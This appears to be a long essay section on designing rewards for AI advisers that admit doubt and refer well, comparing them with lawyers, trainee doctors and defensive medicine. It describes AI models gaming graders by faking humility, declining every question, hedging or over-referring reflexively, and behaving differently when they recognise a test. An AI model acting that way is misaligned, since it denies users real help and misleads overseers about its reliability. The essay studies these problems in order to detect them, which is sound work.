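
The students in that study had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found that the bias can appear within 40 minutes. In his classes at two American law schools, 391 students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case in which the government was asking the Supreme Court to restore a conviction. In each group, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played the judge. Most had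 15 to 30 minutes to read and 10 minutes to argue. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Because the students' roles were assigned at random, at least one side's predictions must have been biased. The gap was about the same in one semester when students had their roles five days in advance.

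Spamann also showed half of the students in two semesters a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 among other students who got their roles in class. The difference could easily be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Telling people to be neutral seems less useful than having them list the weaknesses of their case, which reduced bias in the predictions of Stark and Milyavsky's students.

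The students made their predictions after arguing. Spamann thinks they might have been more neutral if they had studied the case before learning their roles. A developer could test this on an AI adviser by asking it to estimate the client's chance of winning, in some conversations before it drafts the client's argument and in others afterwards. If the estimates differ, the reward should use the one that better matches the outcomes of decided cases.

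Lawyers do not seem to become less overconfident with experience. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial in six to twelve months. UCI News, from the University of California, Irvine, reports that each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case and stated how likely they were to achieve it. Of the lawyers, 44% fell short of the goal, 32% met it and 24% exceeded it. The evidence of overconfidence comes from comparing these results with the lawyers' stated confidence, since the percentages alone would fit perfectly calibrated lawyers who gave themselves a 56% chance on average. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* adds that more experienced lawyers were no more accurate, and that the researchers recommended seeking feedback from third parties.

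Clients may add to the pressure. Tang and Foley, in *The Practice of Law and the Intolerance of Certainty*, argue that people hire lawyers to turn an unresolved problem into a definite outcome, and that law schools teach a style of thinking in which certainty is the ideal. They draw on a study of newly admitted Australian lawyers, many of whom were shocked at how unprepared they were for the uncertainty in ordinary work. That uncertainty often came from dealing with people, where formal rules were little help.

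A law student who is taught to revel in ambiguity can learn to find two readings of a statute and still be unprepared for a client who asks, "Will I win?" A lawyer who answers "probably, but I could be wrong" may lose that client to a more confident rival. A developer who uses client ratings as a reward could put the same pressure on an AI model, because most clients will rate the answer long before they learn whether it was right.

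### One reward for doubt among many for confidence

A developer might add some training tasks that reward an AI adviser for admitting doubt and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the new tasks make up 5% of the total, and each gives 1 mark for a right answer, 0.8 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If every task worked like this, the model would score best by answering only when it was more than 80% sure. But the other 95% give 1 mark for a right answer and nothing for anything else, like most of the AI tests described earlier.

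Suppose also that the model cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, and is 30% sure of an answer. Giving the answer earns 0.3 marks on average. Abstaining earns 0.8 marks on 5% of tasks and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.04. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever the model is more than 4% sure. The table shows how this threshold changes with the share of tasks that reward abstaining. It also includes a version where those tasks instead give nothing for abstaining and deduct 4 marks for a wrong answer.

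| Share of tasks that reward doubt | Threshold with 0.8 marks for abstaining | Threshold with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The two versions set the same threshold when every task uses them, but when only some tasks do, the penalty has more influence because more marks are at stake. But if only 5% of tasks used it, the penalty would have to be 80 marks to bring the overall threshold back to 80%, and a single mistake in the answer key could then take 80 marks from a correct answer. GRPO would cancel the penalty's extra influence because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

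The ordinary tasks may also penalize doubt directly. If their grader scored "I don't know" just 0.05 marks below a wrong answer, then, averaged over all tasks, abstaining would lose 0.0475 marks on the ordinary 95% and gain 0.04 on the other 5%. The model would then score best by never abstaining, even when it was certain to be wrong. A judge who finds a plausible made-up answer more helpful than an admission of not knowing could easily create a gap of that size. Changing how the ordinary tasks score abstention will therefore usually help more than adding a few tasks about humility.

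The calculation assumes that the model learns whatever earns the most marks on average, which real training only approximates. More importantly, it assumes that the model cannot recognise the tasks that reward doubt. If it can, it would earn the most by abstaining on those tasks and guessing on the rest. On 100 questions where it is 30% sure, this would earn 32.5 marks, while always guessing would earn 30 and always abstaining would earn 4. The developer would see excellent results on the tasks that reward doubt, but a patient whose question looked like an ordinary task would still get a guess.

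It also assumes that the model is equally confident on both kinds of task. A developer can change that by using questions that are hard for the model in the tasks that reward doubt. If those tasks supply half of all the questions on which the model is about 30% confident, abstaining at that confidence level earns 0.4 marks on average and guessing earns 0.3. The model should then abstain, even if tasks that reward doubt are still only 5% of the total.

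## How people and AI models fake humility for marks

A reward for admitting doubt can also go wrong. Medical and nursing schools often ask students to write about a recent experience, what they found difficult and what they learned. Suppose the first-year doctor has to hand in such a piece after an uneventful week. An honest account would be short and dull, and she might get a better mark by describing a doubt she never had. An AI adviser can similarly express false doubt if its grader gives marks for sounding humble.

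### Reflective writing for a grade

In *The reflective zombie*, De la Croix and Veen (2018) ask readers to imagine two medical students who wrote identical reflective reports, both got an A−, and scored the same on a questionnaire about reflection. One of them reflected, while the other, the "reflective zombie", only pretended to. The marks cannot show which is which, because both students know what graders expect. One remark the paper quotes about what works is "they like it if you say you cried". A student who reflects and concludes that everything went well may get less credit, since teachers expect reflection to lead to a change.

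Hodges (2015), in *Sea monsters & whirlpools*, compares graded reflection to religious confession, with the student confessing and the teacher judging. He once watched a teacher tell medical students to write about an experience from that week, such as a lapse in professionalism, and hand in their reflections for marking. Macfarlane and Gourlay (2009), in *The reflection game*, compare assessed reflection to a game and argue that educators should reconsider it as a form of assessment. Hodges adds that people who try to report their own thinking can invent parts of it without realising, so a false reflection isn't always deliberate.

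It is unclear how common faking is. *The Relationship Between the Grading of Reflective Journals and Student Honesty* (Genua, 2019) reports a survey of nursing students at five American colleges and universities. Of the 46 who answered whether they had always been honest in their reflective journals, 16 said no. In an earlier survey that Genua adapted, 68% of 34 students considered their reflections at least 80% truthful. Both surveys rely on students to report their own dishonesty truthfully, and only 53 of the 1,249 students Genua invited took part.

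Genua also concludes that grading is related to honesty, but the evidence is poor. The honesty scale combines agreement that honesty is important with agreement that honesty is difficult under grading, so a high score could mean either. The scale's reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.22, and the grading scale's was 0.12. The study did not compare graded journals with ungraded ones, which would have been a better test.

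Other evidence suggests that students' reflections can lack both effort and candour. In *Changes in self-reflective thinking level in writing and educational needs*, medical students rated how sincerely they wrote their reflections, from 1 (absentmindedly) to 5 (with deep thought). Their average rating fell from 3.16 in the pre-medical course to 2.74 two years later. In *To be or not to be a facilitator of reflective learning*, some medical teachers in Thailand suspected students of making up stories, and one found those students very hard to guide. *Through the looking glass*, a review of dental education, reports that students are more likely to censor themselves when they expect assessors to view what they write as negative.

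De la Croix and Veen think a teacher could probably spot a "zombie", a student who only imitates reflection, in a ten-minute conversation, but they don't test this. A developer can change one fact in a case and run it again to see whether the model's doubts change, which a teacher can't do with a student. An AI adviser's doubts are useful to patients if they appear in the right cases, whether or not anything in the model resembles sincere reflection.

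### Honest notes after the Bawa-Garba case

Doctors may also hide real doubts if they think someone will use those doubts as evidence against them. In 2015, an English court convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a child. The General Medical Council later had her struck off, but judges reversed that decision in August 2018. Many doctors believed that the prosecution had used her written reflections against her.

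That belief was mostly wrong. MDDUS's *Reflective practice*, from a defence organisation for doctors and dentists, reports that Bawa-Garba's own defence organisation and the Crown Prosecution Service both denied that her reflective journal was used at the trial. Dyer quotes a similar denial about her electronic portfolio. But her supervisor did refer to her reflections in evidence, so doctors had some reason to worry.

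In a 2018 Pulse survey of 682 GPs, 52% said they had stopped writing reflections for their appraisals or had adapted them, while 42% had made no change. Capsticks' *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* (2018) describes a separate poll of 400 GPs, in which 58% had changed how they recorded reflections. The GPs who replied may have been more worried than most, and some may only have removed details that could identify a patient. But the results are consistent with a fear of exposing incompetence, which *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* (Emery, Jackson and Herrick) calls a known barrier to reflection.

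A developer can create a similar problem by grading a model's written reasoning. If the grader deducts marks for doubts or mistakes in the reasoning, training will tend to remove the doubts from the text, even when the answers don't improve. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides its models' written reasoning from automated graders.

### Referrals that protect the doctor

Doctors can also appear cautious through what they do. *Defensive medicine* means ordering tests or making referrals mainly to avoid complaints and lawsuits. Some definitions include turning away risky patients.

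NICE's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referrals implies that missing one cancer is about as bad as making 32 needless referrals. A doctor worried about lawsuits may mind needless referrals less, because patients rarely sue over them. Suppose she treats a needless referral as a tenth as bad as NICE does. Her threshold would fall to about 0.3%, so she would urgently refer 1,000 patients who each had a 1% chance of cancer. By NICE's weighting, the 10 cancers would earn 320 points and the 990 needless referrals would lose 990, so it would have been better to refer none of these patients urgently.

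It is hard to say how much of medicine is defensive. Records show that a doctor ordered a scan but not why. Researchers can ask, but a doctor may call a scan defensive even if it might have helped the patient, or good practice even if she ordered it only because of the threat of a lawsuit. Comparing regions with different malpractice laws avoids asking about motives, but those regions may also differ in other ways. The Massachusetts and Yorkshire studies did not find that doctors who were uneasy about uncertainty ordered more tests overall, though neither measured fear of being sued.

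A developer does not need to settle this dispute, because a grader can score a referral by whether the patient needed it, whatever the motive for making it. The greater risk is that the developer chooses the weights for missed and unnecessary referrals to protect itself. One missed heart attack could bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, whereas thousands of unnecessary hospital visits might attract no attention. Doctors and patients should therefore help choose the weights.

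### Marks for well-written reasoning

Medical educators also grade how trainees explain their diagnoses. One tool, R-IDEA, scores hospital admission notes on the summary of the case, the list of likely diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives considered. Jiang and colleagues report that agreement between raters was 0.84 for R-IDEA and between 0.53 and 0.64 for the original version, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

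Better agreement between raters does not make the notes more honest. A doctor could settle on a diagnosis by hunch, write a persuasive explanation afterwards, and get full marks from every rater. R-IDEA measures how well the doctor wrote down the reasoning, not whether that reasoning led to the diagnosis. Raters using another tool, ART, give trainees credit for being aware of their own thinking, but this works only if the trainees are sincere.

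The same problem arises with language models. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose a rubric covering seven areas, including the handling of uncertainty, in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. They have not yet tested it and warn that a score is not direct evidence of a model's internal reasoning. To find out whether a stated reason affected a model's answer, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In an earlier review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study of this kind, and it used multiple-choice questions. Asking the model instead is unreliable, because models often wrongly predict how a change to the prompt would affect their answers.

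A long rubric can also hide serious omissions. The review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues that scored models on five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety. If a rubric had 30 one-mark items and four safety items worth five marks each, a model that earned 85% of the marks in the first group and 37% in the second would score 66% overall, despite missing most of the safety marks.

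The review recommends capping the score when a response fails on safety, so that marks for other things cannot make up for the failure. If the cap were 40%, a reply that never mentioned an ambulance to the man with chest pain would score at most 40%, however well it explained its doubts.

### How models overdo doubt

The simplest way for a model to look humble is to decline every question. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions, giving 1 mark for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a mark they varied, r, for "I don't know". Answering earns more on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

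| Mark for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Granite (2B) declined | Qwen (4B) declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. With 0.3 marks for abstaining, it would average 0.3 by declining everything and about −0.06 by answering everything. In the run with 0 marks for abstaining, it got 15% of all questions right and 6% wrong, and declined the rest. With 0.3 marks for abstaining, the same behaviour would average about 0.32, so choosing which questions to answer would gain it only about 0.02 marks per question over declining everything.

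Training may also have made it hard for the models to stop answering "I don't know". Jha and colleagues used GRPO, and a model trained this way learns nothing from a question once it gives that answer every time. They tested each model on only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model also declined almost everything when the penalty for errors was high.

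A model can instead keep answering and add a caveat to every answer. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' test already did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and a grader that gave a mark for every hedge would make them useless.

Referral can also become automatic. ChatGPT Health often told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, and the psychiatric chatbots mostly erred by overstating urgency. For patients, the effect is much like that of defensive medicine. These results cannot show whether training rewarded unnecessary referrals, and the companies may have wanted cautious products.

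Models can also report whatever confidence level earns the most marks. Some of Tan and colleagues' models did this by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A grader who prefers assured answers would instead give models an incentive to report high confidence.

### Four checks for gaming

A developer can catch much of this by checking whether a model expresses doubt more often on questions it tends to get wrong. Jha and colleagues' results for Qwen show how the check works. The middle row comes from the run with 0.3 marks for abstaining. For the last row, they first trained the model on examples with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know", then gave it 0.1 marks for abstaining.

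| Qwen (4B) | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.3 marks for abstaining | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Random examples, then 0.1 marks | 51.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% |

Before training, about 71% of the answers Qwen gave were right. If it had declined another 34 questions in every 100 at random, it would have given about 24 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. After training with 0.3 marks for abstaining, it gave about 17 fewer of each. Its abstentions therefore avoided more errors than random ones would have, but it gave up about one right answer for each error it avoided.

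The model in the last row fails the check. It output "I don't know" almost three times as often as before, but its right answers fell by 14 points and its wrong answers did not fall. It seems to have learned the phrase without learning when to use it. Training on random examples does not always have this effect. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite this way on maths problems, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

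A developer can't tell from these totals which questions the model declined, because training may also have changed some of its answers. The developer should therefore check how many of the declined questions an earlier copy of the model got right, much as Mohamadi and colleagues did with their unpenalized copy. To check hedges, the developer can compare how often they appear in right and wrong answers.

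Coverage on easy questions is another useful check. The developer can collect questions that the model answered correctly on every one of several tries before training, and see whether it still answers them plainly afterwards. The questions have to be easy for this model, since people and models find different things hard. Granite with 0.3 marks for abstaining would fail this check completely, but a developer who looked only at its errors would find none.

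Paired cases can expose reflex referrals. Suppose each pair describes two patients with a cough, only one of whom has also coughed up blood. The adviser passes if it refers that patient urgently and does not refer the other. If it refers 90% of patients regardless of the facts, it will refer 90% of those who need a referral but pass only about 9% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.1). No adviser that ignores the decisive fact can be expected to pass more than 25%. The developer should also include pairs that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's name, where the advice should stay the same.

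Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend this kind of test for stated reasoning. If an adviser says it is sending a patient to hospital because of the blood, removing the blood from the case should usually change its advice. If the advice stays the same, either the stated reason was not decisive or the patient had another good reason to go, so a doctor should review both versions of the case before counting the result as a failure.

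Finally, the developer can check whether a caveat changes what the reader should do. One group of readers sees the reply with the caveat, another sees it without, and both say what they would do next. "I am an AI and can make mistakes" will probably make no difference to the man with chest pain, but "If the pain comes back after you leave hospital, call an ambulance even if today's tests were normal" might. Some honest caveats will fail this check, such as telling a grieving family that nobody knows why a patient died. The grader should not deduct marks for those, or give marks for a caveat merely because it is there.

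## Where training an AI model differs from supervising a trainee

Checks for gaming matter more for a model than for a trainee, because training pushes a model to exploit flaws in a marking scheme far harder than any course pushes a trainee. Models and trainees also differ in what motivates them, what they know about a case and who they can refer it to. Some of these differences make a good assessment for trainees less effective as a reward for a model, while others help the developer.

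### Pressure on the marking scheme

Suppose an examiner's checklist has a flaw that affects one case in 200, such as giving a mark for the word "senior" even if the candidate never calls anyone. A trainee who is marked on 300 cases will meet the flaw once or twice and probably never notice. A model that gives eight responses to each of 25,600 questions, the size of Mohamadi and colleagues' medical training set, gets about 205,000 marks in one pass, and the flaw could affect about 1,000 of them. Each time, training makes responses that gain from the flaw slightly more likely, even if the model never notices it.

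Students also find flaws in how they are graded, and a tip that mentioning crying in a reflective essay earns marks can reach a whole year group in an afternoon. But a student can ignore the tip, whereas training an AI model reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

Examiners can protect a test by keeping it secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a way to test AI models against experts' standards, publishes the standards but withholds the test questions so that companies cannot train their models to fit the questions. A developer can't hide a reward from the model being trained, because each score reveals part of it. The developer should therefore expect to repair the reward during training, by reading the highest-scoring responses, and should judge the finished model on cases that never contributed to the reward.

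### Reasons to refer well other than marks

A trainee also answers to her conscience, her colleagues, a regulator and possibly a court. If doctors refer well because of these influences, a reward copied from their examinations would leave out the cause of good referral. In *Professionalism and the know‐do gap*, Leonard and Masatu (2010) argue that professionalism should lead at least some health workers to treat patients well without any outside incentive.

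Studies with undercover patients suggest that health workers may know what to do for a patient and still not do it. In China and Delhi, actors posing as patients with symptoms of tuberculosis visited health workers. Some weeks later, researchers asked the same health workers what they would do for a hypothetical patient with identical symptoms. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that they chose a chest X-ray or sputum test more often for the hypothetical patient than for the actors, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. They also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they said they would. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes the same gap using a measure that also counted referral as correct, so the gap may well extend to referral.

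Being watched seems to narrow the gap between doctors' usual practice and their best. *Using the Hawthorne effect to examine the gap* compared how Tanzanian doctors usually worked with how they worked when a researcher observed them, and found that some employers got doctors to work close to their best. The Center for Global Development describes a related study of 39 Tanzanian health facilities, where care improved when other doctors watched but quickly returned to its earlier level.

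Marks give some indication of later conduct. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* followed 9,340 American doctors. Those with the lowest supervisor ratings for professionalism and communication were 1.20 times as likely to be in the highest group for patient complaints a year later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate examinations to later sanctions. But the workplace may matter more than the person. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variation in American patients' risk of dying in hospital to the physician and 12% to the hospital, although hospitals also differ in the patients they treat.

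These studies show that doctors who can give the right answer often don't act on it, and that being observed changes how often they do. None of the studies separates the effect of conscience from the effects of colleagues, licensing or the threat of a lawsuit, and none shows that any of these produces good referral.

A model does not have to get through a busy clinic and earns nothing from selling medicines, so these causes of the gap do not apply to it. Its parameters also stay the same after training unless the developer changes them, so it will not slip back into old habits as the Tanzanian doctors did. However, a model has no career to protect. If a ward or regulator would punish a doctor for something, such as a false statement in a referral note, the developer has to penalize it in the reward or block it with software outside the model.

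### From the test to ordinary use

Assessors assume that candidates will behave in practice as they do in an examination. The studies with undercover patients give reason to doubt this for doctors, and there are separate reasons to doubt it for models.

Developers usually test a model through an API, which lets a program send it questions directly, while most people use a chat website or app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated answers were 2.1 points more consistent. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings and hidden instructions did not reliably remove the difference. The companies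 don't reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window, so some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models.

The required answer format can matter much more. In their first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, and always did when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with letter answers and all 25 times in free text, while two Claude models were always correct in both formats. In the team's later experiment, on the original ChatGPT Health cases, free text produced more apparent errors, so developers can't assume that either format is stricter. They should grade an AI adviser on the kind of message users will receive.

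Even a good message may not help the person who reads it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios with one of three models or with any other source they liked. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models alone, and to language models that played patients and consulted the same three models.

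| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care no more often than those without one, and were worse at naming conditions. Much of the information was lost between the user and the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, and people often left it out of their final answers. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. When two people described the same kind of bleeding in the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

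The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. But the results are a warning about training with simulated patients, because their success in naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success on the same scenarios. If a developer uses simulated patients, those patients should leave out facts and misread advice about as often as real users do, and the developer should still test the finished adviser on people.

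### Whether models recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, much as the Tanzanian doctors did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the numbers that six open models compute while reading a prompt. In each model, a simple classifier could use these numbers to separate test questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in style, since benchmark questions rarely read like chat messages.

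A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

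It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) added or removed statements about being tested in models' written reasoning, and according to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that a note saying the prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models given it. But such a note is far more obvious than the clues in an ordinary test, where the effect is probably smaller.

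None of these experiments measured referral, but a developer should still worry that an AI adviser will refer less carefully when a case looks like a message from a tired parent than when it looks like an examination question. One remedy is to replay the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and let the new model continue them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that in earlier work this brought how often models recognized a test close to the level in live use. The developer can use such openings in training and in tests, then compare the adviser's referral rate in tests with its rate on similar cases in live use.

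### One message and no second appointment

A first-year doctor who is unsure about a man with chest pain can examine him, order a test and come back in an hour. An AI adviser often gets only a single message and no report of what happened afterwards.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, adding the missing examination findings and test results to a case raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But it missed 56.2% of emergencies with the extra information and 46.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* acknowledges that its single-message test could not show whether models would ask for more history or notice a distorted account.

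Doctors also learn by waiting to see whether a symptom persists, which tests based on a single message leave out. In an invented example, 1,000 people have had a cough for a few days, and 20 of them have cancer. Three weeks later, 18 of those 20 are still coughing, as are 280 of the other 980. The table applies NICE's implied weight of 32 needless referrals for each missed cancer to these figures.

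| Policy | Cancers referred | Needless referrals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone now | 20 | 980 | −340 |
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer those still coughing after three weeks | 18 | 280 | 296 |

Waiting is the best policy here, unless the delay does serious harm. A general practitioner can ask the patient to book another appointment, but an AI adviser has to put the whole plan in its message: "If you are still coughing in three weeks, or if you cough up blood before then, see your doctor." If only half of the patients follow the plan, its score falls to 148.

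A grader who scored only the decision to wait would give this message the same mark as "It's just a cough." The reward should cover both possible outcomes. Waiting is the right advice for a patient who gets better, but the grader should also check whether the message said what to do, and when, if the patient doesn't.

### When there is nobody to refer to

Referral works only if someone can take the case. A trainee on a ward can call a senior doctor, but many people ask an AI adviser because they can't get a doctor's appointment or afford a lawyer. Telling them only to see a professional may not help them at all.

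There is little evidence on how well models serve these users. The ChatGPT Health test added statements about insurance, transport or work to some cases and found no significant effect on urgency, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Urgency shouldn't change, since an uninsured man with a clot in his lung needs a hospital as much as anyone. But the score did not depend on whether the patient could follow the advice.

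Records from health services can miss these people altogether. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* used assessments from Germany's medical on-call service to write test cases. The records cover only patients who reached the service, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A developer who trained a model on such cases would mostly be teaching it about people who had already managed to get help.

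Suppose a tenant has an eviction hearing on Thursday and tells the AI adviser that she can't pay a lawyer. The reply "See a housing lawyer before Thursday, because you could lose your home" includes a destination, a deadline and a reason. If the referral is worth 10 points to someone who can follow it, but only one in ten tenants in her position can, it is worth 1 point on average. Telling her to attend the hearing, which papers to bring and where to ask about free legal help might be worth 4 points to each of them. The best reply includes both, and the reward should credit both.

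The American Bar Association's emergency rule, which limits lawyers working outside their field to what is reasonably necessary, is a useful model for this. An AI adviser following it would explain how to prepare for Thursday but would not draft a complicated defence it cannot check. Developers could write each training case in two versions, one in which the user can reach a professional and one in which they can't. The stated urgency should be the same in both, but where the AI refers the user and what it advises in the meantime should change.

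A reward for helping people who lack access to a professional could also teach the model to keep work it should refer, as the Scottish solicitor did with the shareholders' agreement. The grader should therefore deduct marks if the model stops recommending a professional as soon as the user mentions money.

### What developers can do that supervisors cannot

A developer can show a model the same case as often as they like, changing one fact each time, without the model remembering earlier versions. A supervisor can't do this with a doctor, who would remember the patient. In the ChatGPT Health study, researchers used this method in borderline cases by adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. The share of answers in which the recommended urgency changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%.

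They found an even clearer fault in the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests don't make such thoughts less dangerous. A supervisor who saw only one of these conversations could not have known that the blood tests made the difference.

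Developers can also measure rare mistakes more precisely than supervisors can. If the true referral rate is 80%, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about 13 percentage points for a doctor who sees ten cancers, but by less than one point for an AI adviser tested on 2,000 past cancers. The quality of the records limits these test cases, and the German data often gave ages, vital signs and the duration of symptoms only in broad categories.

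A model also doesn't lose standing by admitting doubt, so it has no equivalent of the Australian students' worry about being a burden. But the developer still has to correct any grader that gives confident answers higher scores because they sound confident.

Expressions of doubt may be less informative when they carry no penalty. A junior doctor who tells an impatient consultant "I'm not sure" probably means it, because she risks disapproval. But in Moon's test, adding one line to the prompt made the models decline most questions, and Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning led a model to abstain every time. Users can rely on a model's doubt only after the developer has checked that the model isn't expressing it just to earn reward.

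These advantages offset much of the extra pressure of training, because a developer can search for flaws on a scale that no medical school could match. They help much less when a real person leaves out symptoms, misreads the reply or has no way to see a doctor, because replaying 100,000 well-written cases will not show what happens in those situations. The comparison with trainees is therefore most reliable for scoring a decision on known facts and least reliable for predicting how much users will benefit.

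### Whether decision theory is enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and say that developers never needed the example of doctors or lawyers. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, already gives the thresholds for answering and referring, and the penalties that make it best to state confidence honestly.

This objection has a lot of merit. The mathematics also exposes mistakes in the professions' own schemes, such as formula scoring, the mild penalties in the Tehran examinations, and ranking doctors by the share of their referrals that turn out to be cancer. A developer who knew the theory but nothing about medicine could have avoided all three.

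But the theory needs someone to supply the possible actions, their drawbacks and accurate records of what happened. The professions know a good deal about how this information can be wrong or incomplete. A developer with a perfect formula would still train a model to refer too little if the only records were referral letters, because these leave out the cases that should have been referred but weren't. The developer also couldn't learn from the formula what a good referral includes, or what to do when no specialist is available. Supervisors have also learned to ask whether a trainee reports truthfully.

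The professions' knowledge of gaming is less distinctive. Educators have long known that students write what earns marks, but AI researchers found the same problem in models on their own, and they can predict it with decision theory once someone spots the loophole. Loopholes are hard to spot, and examples from another field may help. The undercover patients are probably the most useful example, since they show that the same person can give a correct answer on paper and poor care in practice.

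A developer could test the objection by training two copies of an AI adviser. The first copy's reward would use only the probabilities and harms of missed and needless referrals. The second's would add criteria for a good referral and cases where no professional is available, both written by doctors and lawyers. Real users would consult both copies, and the developer would compare how many of those who needed help got it in time. The sceptic would be right if the two copies did equally well.
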